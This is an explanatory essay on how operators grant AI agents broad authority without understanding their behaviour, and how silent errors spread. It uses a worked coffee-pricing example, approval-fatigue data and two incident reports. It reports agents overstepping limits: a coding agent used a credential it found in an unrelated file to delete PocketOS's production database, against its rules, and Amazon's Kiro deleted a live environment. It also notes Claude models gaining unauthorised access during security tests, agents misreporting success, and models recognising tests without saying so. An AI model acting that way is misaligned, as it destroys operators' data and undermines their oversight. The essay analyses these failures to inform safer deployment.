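# Giving AI agents authority without understanding their behaviour, and how their errors spread unnoticed

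## Agents, permissions and silent errors

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent may search a company's files, change rows in its database, send an email and then report that the work is done. Businesses and private users now use agents to work on software, accounts, customer records and public websites. They often cannot predict in detail which actions an agent will take, or list everything that its permissions allow. This matters most when an agent makes a mistake that triggers no warning, because later steps then rely on the incorrect result.

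### What an agent consists of

The model in an agent only produces output, mostly text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that output into action. The harness sends the model the goal, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a request, for example to run a database query. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as this loop, including the decision about when to stop.

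Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing a model and a harness together. It also warns that an agent's behaviour varies between attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### Where the authority comes from

A tool connects an agent to another system, and most useful systems require a credential, such as a key, token or password, that lets whoever holds it act there. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. This protocol relies on OAuth, an older standard for issuing tokens that carry permissions, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A system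 that receives a valid token checks what the token permits, but not whether the request makes sense.

An agent's authority is everything it is able to do in a system, which can be far more than anyone intended. *The Hard Part of Agentic AI Is Authority, Not Accuracy* (Hunt, 2026) distinguishes who may start an agent from what the agent may do once it calls a tool. When a company runs an agent inside an employee's own login session, the agent silently inherits the ability to do everything the employee could do, and can do it many times over in parallel. Hunt also points out that instructions don't limit this authority. An operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and grants its permissions, may tell it to change only the current user's records, but that instruction never reaches the database. If the agent's credential covers every user's records, so does its authority.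 Hunt, the chief technology officer of the technology firm Caylent, draws on experience with clients' systems rather than a study, but both points are easy to verify.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out a rule for limiting authority that they called least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, since a program can only damage what it can reach. The rule also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs hold any given privilege.

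A programmer can read a conventional program's code and list the operations it needs, but an agent chooses its operations while it works. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the industry, as an open question, how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The operator has to guess which permissions the agent will need, and a guess that is too narrow stops the agent halfway through the job. If the guess is too broad, the agent works, and the operator may have no reason to look at the permissions again.

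### Three things an operator may not understand

The most obvious gap in understanding is how the agent will behave. Testing can measure how often an agent succeeds at a type of task, but it can't establish what the agent will do in a particular case, such as when it handles a customer's file after reading an email that wasn't in the tests.

It is hard to determine everything a permission allows, even without AI. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user named O'Hara could in any way get access to a certain file. Checking the file's access list for O'Hara's name is not enough, because O'Hara might be able to edit the list, or change who may edit it, and so on upwards. A permission to manage settings can therefore look modest but allow nearly everything. Agents have deleted live systems using access their operators gave them.

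An operator may also not know what else depends on the system. They may know exactly which table of orders an agent can update, but have never heard of the program that reads the table every night. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define trust as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance may be "only implicit, even unthinking". Whoever wrote the nightly program trusted the order table in this way, probably when only people edited it.

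These gaps need different remedies, because testing the agent more does not reveal what a token permits, and someone who reads the token's permissions carefully will still not learn about the nightly program.

### Errors that raise no alarm

From here on, an error is a wrong step, or the wrong belief or data that it leaves behind. A failure is a wrong final result, or harm done. The distinction follows Avižienis and colleagues, who define an error as a part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three terms to AI agents. Many errors never become failures, because a later step overwrites the bad value or nobody uses it.

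A silent error produces no alarm, crash or message, so work continues as if nothing were wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call such an error latent. They use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, which is usually much easier to notice. An error propagates when later steps, other agents or other systems reuse it.

Hunt describes an agent that invents a date, which ends up in a database command. The command overwrites the wrong rows, and the agent reports success. To trace such an error further, suppose a British wholesaler buys coffee from a supplier. At the end of April it pays for March and April together, using its own order records without waiting for an invoice. The supplier has written that the price rises from £10 to £11 a bag on 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April. A clerk asks an agent to apply the new price to all orders from that date.

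The agent reads the date the American way, as 4 March. Nothing flags this, because both readings are valid dates. If the date in the letter had been 13/04/2026, the American reading would have made the month 13, and most software would have rejected it.

Next the agent sends the database a command to set the price to £11 on every order dated 4 March or later. The database checks that the credential permits changes to the order table, that the command is well formed and that the date exists. All three checks pass, and the database reports changing 412 rows. That is far too many, but neither the clerk nor the agent had worked out how many to expect. The agent reports that it has updated the prices. Anthropic's guide advises testers to check the actual state of the system rather than rely on such reports, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. That check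 would not catch this error, because the prices really have changed. Someone would have to compare the rows with the supplier's letter.

At the end of April, a program builds a report of what the wholesaler owes. It multiplies quantities by prices and adds up the results correctly, but the old prices are no longer in the table, so it has nothing to compare the new ones with. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that a stored item can be wrong even when a check confirms it is intact.

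Finally, the payment system takes the total from the report. It confirms that the supplier's account is on the approved list, that the total is under the limit and that it matches the order table. The total matches because the report came from the same altered rows. The wholesaler ordered 6,000 bags between 4 March and 2 April, so it pays £6,000 too much.

The misread date and the altered rows are errors, and the overpayment is the failure. Only one step in the chain was wrong. The supplier is the first party with a separate record of the right price, but its bookkeeper may not mention the overpayment. In Hunt's version, nobody notices for six weeks. By then, a company that keeps backups for thirty days may have no easy way to restore the original data.

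How far an error spreads also depends on how tightly the systems are connected. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) that some accidents are a normal product of certain systems, however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can foresee, and they are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone understands it. Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, operators there could easily have handled each of four failures on its own.

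*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts Perrow's diagnosis but finds his conclusion too gloomy. It argues that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backup devices, which does make systems more complex. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its couplings. Air traffic control loosens them by keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The wholesaler could do something similar by holding payments for a week while someone compares the total with earlier ones. This argument seems right for most office systems, where a delay costs money but rarely makes the process impossible. However, companies would have to give up some of the speed for which they bought the agent.

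### The arithmetic of many steps

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82), 69 steps about half the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

If a check after every step catches 70% of errors, and someone repairs whatever it catches, the chance of an uncaught error at any one step falls from 1% to 0.3%. The chance of getting through 20 steps without one rises to 0.997^20, or about 94%.

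| Steps | At least one error | At least one uncaught error, with the 70% check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 6% |
| 69 | 50% | 19% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

An imperfect check therefore helps considerably, though the benefit shrinks as tasks get longer. Both results depend on assumptions that may not hold in real systems.

One assumption behind p^n is that errors are independent. The exact chance that all steps succeed is the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on; p^n uses the same p for every step. Take 100 runs of 20 steps each, with 20 wrong steps among the 2,000. If the wrong steps fall independently, about 82 runs have no errors. If they all fall in a single run, because one misreading makes every later step wrong, 99 runs have no errors.

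In tests, actual agents have completed long chains of work more often than the formula for independent errors predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) had agents carry out segments of work with software services, both singly and in chains where later segments depended on earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments on average, so if errors were independent it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains. It passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which did not repeat every intermediate check for the chains, and part is probably real competence. Failures were concentrated in segments that coped badly with what earlier steps had left behind, so dependence can also make a particular step harder than it looks in isolation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. It describes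 an alternative pattern in which runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. The formula is best treated as a baseline, and measured losses, such as those from repeated edits to one document, are stronger evidence.

The other assumption is that the checks catch 70% of the errors this agent actually makes, whatever caused them. Two independent checks of that quality would let through 9% of errors. If the second is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, the two together still let through 30%. Worse, a checker built on the same model as the agent may also read 03/04 as 4 March, and so miss the errors the agent is prone to. If it catches only 20% of those, the chance of an uncaught error over 20 steps is about 15%, hardly better than with no check. Avižienis and colleagues use the term common-mode failures for failures that arise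 from similar errors, which often share a cause. The wholesaler's payment system had such a weakness, since it tested the report against the same rows that had made it wrong.

A person is the natural candidate for an independent check, but the classic warning about human supervision comes from industrial plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves people to supervise the process and take over when it goes wrong, while depriving them of the practice that maintains their skill and the current knowledge of the plant they need to step in. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a developing failure by compensating for it until it is out of hand, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Bainbridge also had little faith in the usual way of keeping operators attentive, which is to make them fill in a log by hand, because people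 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

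## How users let agents act without asking, and what they know when they do

The designers of an agent have to decide when it should ask a person for permission. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could approve each request or change the settings so that the agent stopped asking. Their choices are some of the best available evidence on how people give agents authority, but nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the findings.

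### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combined two sets of data. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but almost all of that work is programming. They also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude models into their own products. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link calls from the same task, so they saw each action on its own. Privacy rules kept them from reading the records, so they had a Claude model classify the data and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

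People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without asking for any permission (full automatic approval) in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent partway through around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

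In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so people were involved least often where the work was probably hardest to check.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that edits hundreds of files counts for far more in the sample than one that sends a single payment, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. A reversible action also does damage if nobody notices the mistake in time, as with the coffee wholesaler's prices.

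### Earned trust or habit

Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company's internal figures fit this account. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who see results like these have some reason to give an agent more freedom.

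Habit could produce much of the same data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. At the end of March, Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) reported Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

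Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Judging how well people review commands requires knowing what share of the dangerous ones they stop, which can't be worked out from ordinary approval counts.

Anthropic tried to measure how often users refuse dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

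The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people at work may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change. Still, when users approve commands one at a time, habit seems to explain the drop from 17% to 5% within a session better than growing knowledge does, since nothing about the agent had made the dangerous command safer.

It is much less clear whether experienced users make up for this by watching and interrupting. A user who is asked to approve each action can object by refusing, but one who has switched the prompts off can only interrupt, so interruptions should rise even if people object no more often. Suppose a turn contains four prompts and a user refuses 3% of prompts, independently of one another. That user would object in about 11% of turns (1 − 0.97^4), which is more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt.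 A fair comparison would add refusals to interruptions for both groups, but the published figures don't allow it.

Another explanation, as Anthropic notes, is that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The heaviest users may also have differed from everyone else from the start. The usage curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

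The most common recorded reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People are much less likely to notice that an agent has misread a date than that it is stuck, and the study did not measure how many errors they missed. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent detects an ambiguity. If it reads 03/04 as 4 March without ever producing the alternative, 3 April, it will not ask which date is meant.

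A better test would plant realistic errors in the work agents do for experienced users who no longer approve each action, and count how many the users catch. Without such a test, the usage data show that people grant agents more authority over time, but not whether they have learned enough to justify it.

### Permissions wider than they look

According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts Python or Node, two programs that run other programs. A user may write such a rule only to stop approving routine scripts, but a Python script can delete files or send data over the network, so Anthropic considers the rule practically equivalent to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks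 bypassed altogether.

People seem to exercise more judgment over larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject plans more often than commands partly because of taste, since a plan offers more to disagree with than a command to list some files. Even so, the rejection rate suggests that people can review an agent's work at the level of the plan, where they have their own opinion to compare it with. However, a plan to apply a new price to "all orders from that date" would have exposed the wholesaler's error only if it spelled out the date.

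Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans have run in auto mode by default, unless the user had chosen another setting. An automated classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Since the default changed, the number of people who let an agent act without asking has been a weaker measure of trust, because many of them will just have kept it.

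In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the commands that the classifier let through, so using both checks would have stopped 943. Those 6 were about 5% of what the classifier missed, whereas the testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so the two checks were not independent. Someone who saw only a few prompts a day might examine them more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

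Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. On the available evidence, the classifier looks better than approval by tired users, but it targets visibly dangerous commands, which don't include a well-formed price update with the wrong date. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

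### What developers disclose

An operator who wants to rely on more than habit might start with the developer's own safety tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the public could learn about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It covers products that act with some independence, can change things in other systems and need no engineering skill to set up. It records 45 items of information about each, drawn from public documents and correspondence with the companies.

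No results of internal safety tests were found for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing on testing by outsiders was found for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, documents in which developers report how they tested a product and what they found. The other products relied at most on tests of the underlying model without its tools, memory and harness.

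The index has eight items on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, or 240 in all, and 135 of them were empty. The gaps were largest for business agents:

| Type of agent | Number in the index | Safety items with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Chat agents with tools | 12 | 44% |

An empty item means only that the researchers found nothing public, so a developer may have run tests without publishing them. Large customers may receive documents under confidentiality agreements, and only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. The index is also a year old, and products in this market change every few months. But in the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found that developers published ample information about capabilities and little about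 safety, so the imbalance isn't new.

Business agents raise a further difficulty because two organisations build them. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a customer fills in templates and chooses the events that trigger the agent. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform's developer cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves. HubSpot reports that a security firm tested the product, but it does not publish the methods or results. More disclosure would help, but no report from HubSpot could cover the particular agent a customer assembles, so the customer has to test it.

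### Right once and right every time

People usually test an agent informally by trying it on a few examples. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of easy questions, shows how misleading this can be. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

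Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% on the question families when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The models could therefore answer the questions, but not reliably. Much of the drop is to be expected, because four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 89% of the time.

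A demonstration usually reflects the agent's single-try success rate, or something better. A salesperson or curious employee gives the agent one example in one wording, and it very probably works. If it doesn't, they may change the wording and try again, which brings the result closer to the 100%. The observer then concludes that the agent can do this kind of task.

After deployment, an agent gets the same kind of task in hundreds of slightly different forms, and nobody picks its best attempt. An agent that reads delivery notes correctly 97% of the time will misread about 15 in every 500. The stricter score matters because operators delegate whole kinds of task rather than single examples. If a model handles 86% of question families consistently, a successful demonstration would give the wrong impression for about one family in seven.

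These percentages do not transfer directly to office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is more worrying for agents that read screenshots than for those that handle only text. The exam also involved no tools or long tasks. An agent's harness might catch some of the errors, or pass them on to later steps.

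The choice of model makes a large difference. One tested model gave consistent answers on only 18.6% of the families, although it got nearly every family right at least once in four tries. An operator who demonstrates an agent with the best model and then deploys it with a cheaper one has learned very little about how the deployed agent will behave.

### Explaining a model or testing it

Testing shows what a model does but not why. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, not from rules that developers write line by line. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. If they could explain a model completely, an operator might be able to rely on that explanation in situations nobody had tested.

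Researchers do not yet fully understand the mechanisms inside models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of reaching that understanding, which had proved difficult. The team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

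Anyone who supervises an agent can read its output and its written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning out. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who follows an agent's commentary may therefore see less of what determines its actions.

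Researchers have partial methods for interpreting a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A good reconstruction is a sign that the description contains real information, although the training doesn't directly reward accuracy. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind for monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

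Some researchers are more hopeful about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that neurons, the basic units of modern models, are mostly understandable. In a preliminary audit of one language model, about 90% of the neuron roles examined had one main job, and only 2% to 4% made no sense yet. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found neurons describable and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to predict what an agent will do with a particular customer's file.

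People can usually delegate to an agent safely without knowing how it works internally. Employers give clerks access to accounts without understanding how the clerks' brains work. They rely on experience of similar work and limit what a new clerk can do. For an agent, the equivalent is knowing from tests how often it produces a wrong result with the tools and kind of input it will be given.

Learning how often an agent fails takes more work than most people expect. If an agent completes 300 independent, representative runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Someone also has to check each result against an independent record, or unnoticed errors will count as successes. The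 old results may no longer apply after a change of model or tools.

Agents can also behave differently outside tests, a weakness of testing that explanations might one day remedy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. Operators can reduce this problem by testing on real work with little at stake and widening the agent's permissions gradually, which is also official advice. They still need to limit the damage that an untested action could do, because these steps cannot remove the problem entirely.

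Anyone who lets an agent act without asking needs to know what it can access as well as how it tends to behave. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in earlier system cards.

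## Two agents that deleted live systems

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a programming agent working on an unrelated task deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers rely on. Four months earlier, an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had reportedly deleted a live system and interrupted a service for 13 hours. In both cases, the permissions were broader than the people involved had expected. Amazon says the permissions were the cause and the agent's involvement was a coincidence. Others think agents misuse permissions in ways that people would not.

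### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, replied on 28 April in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides had interests to protect, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway markets its services to people who use agents. They agree on most of the main steps.

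The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which stores a database's files. This required a token for Railway's API, through which programs send commands to Railway. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

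It then sent a single request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the ID of the volume that held the production database. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

Some later retellings name the wrong credential. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key and used it to reach the database. But the command that Crane printed, which Abdelwahab also quotes, goes to Railway's API and has a place for a Railway token. The difference matters because AWS lets customers restrict a key to particular operations, while Railway's customers could not restrict the tokens they created for themselves in this way.

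### What the token allowed

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where its services appear. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete live data, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known. Abdelwahab says it was an account token, the broadest kind.

Crane also claims that every Railway token is all-powerful, which is not quite right. Narrower types existed before the incident, as an August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* confirms. Abdelwahab describes three that customers can create for their own programs:

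| Type of token | Where it works | Could it delete PocketOS's production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the account | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if the volume is in that workspace |
| Project | One project, or one environment within it | Only if it covers production |

These types differ in where a token works but not in what it can do there, so Crane's complaint is correct on this point. In September 2026 a Railway user, 0xsikipon, reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens could create, update and delete volumes, though not rename them. If the same was true in April, even the narrowest token that covered PocketOS's live environment could have deleted its live database. A staging-only token would have prevented the loss, but PocketOS presumably also needed the token to change its live service's web addresses.

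Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed" and that Railway's design made it hard to see which one to pick. A narrower scope did exist, but operators apparently could not create a token that could only change domains, as least privilege requires. Railway also had a method with finer permissions, but designed it for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

Nobody gave the agent this token for its task, which is another problem that choosing a better token would not have solved. PocketOS let the agent read files, and one of them contained the token, so permission to read files amounted to permission to delete the production database. Someone who checked the agent's settings would have found nothing about databases. To know the agent's authority, PocketOS would have had to search every file the agent could read for credentials and work out what each one allowed.

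PocketOS had relied partly on instructions to prevent this kind of action. Crane says that both the project's own rules and Cursor's standard ones included such instructions. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. In its reply, the "confession" of the title, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

This text is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because the model wrote it afterwards, in response to a question, and could have produced a plausible explanation whatever caused the action. The explanation fits the facts, but others would too. One of the rules the model quoted and said it had broken is also narrower than Crane suggests. It covers only destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a Git command, although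 the same reasoning clearly applies. None of these rules reached Railway, whose system checked only the token.

Crane also points out that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy a production environment. The agent sent its request with curl, a general program for sending data over the web. Permission to run curl, like permission to run Python, therefore covers both harmless and destructive actions. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether anyone had a chance to refuse.

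### Backups within the agent's reach

PocketOS had backups of the volume, but Railway kept them in the volume itself. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which was still there in December 2026. A customer could schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups going back as far as 89 days and lose them all with one command.

Such a backup would help a company whose agent had changed the wrong rows, as the coffee wholesaler's did, so Crane goes too far in arguing that it protects against nothing that matters. But it is useless when someone deletes the volume, and an operator who sees a list of recent backups on a dashboard can easily overlook this limitation.

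The most recent backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, PocketOS's payment provider, kept billing them.

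Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday 26 April, two days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes, but they count from when Cooper got involved. Press reports also give a figure of 30 hours, which is how much time had passed when Crane wrote the account. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply, so the delay until Sunday is puzzling.

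According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who have not set up backups. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway does not make clear which copies it used to recover PocketOS's data, but Crane could not see or restore them without Railway's help. PocketOS could not have planned on having them, and for most of the weekend it did not know whether recovery was possible.

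Railway has since changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. Railway also delays the deletion of backups. An operator who doesn't want to depend on the hosting company can keep another copy elsewhere, under a credential the agent cannot read, since an agent that can read the credential could delete that copy too.

### The interruption at Amazon

The AWS case is harder to reconstruct because Amazon has not published its internal review. The main source is the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which appeared late on 19 February 2026, according to TechTarget. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, to change a system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The system,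 which customers use to check their AWS spending, was interrupted for 13 hours.

Cloud engineers often delete an environment and recreate it from a stored description when that is quicker than finding the fault. This usually does no harm on a test system, but on a live system customers have to wait until the rebuild is finished.

Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. The engineers made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

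In a reply published on 20 February, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

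Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause of this incident, but they disagree more about whether there was a second one. Three employees said that an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that "in both instances" the cause was user error, and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A day later it called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are consistent only if Amazon was denying that the second incident affected AWS, rather than that it happened.

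Amazon said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack pointed out that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

The dispute resumed in March over Amazon's retail website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Fortune also described an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly announced that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

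In a second statement, on 11 March, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements and noted that the Financial Times had corrected parts of its first report. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, yet Amazon described the cause in the same statement as "unrelated to AI".

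That description is accurate only if the tool's part in producing the advice stops mattering once the engineer decides to follow it. It seems more accurate to say that the tool based bad advice on an old wiki page, the engineer followed it, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. As with the wholesaler's misread date, each step relied on the one before. Blaming the engineer also makes it harder to see that the wiki needed correcting, although Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

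### Could a person have done the same?

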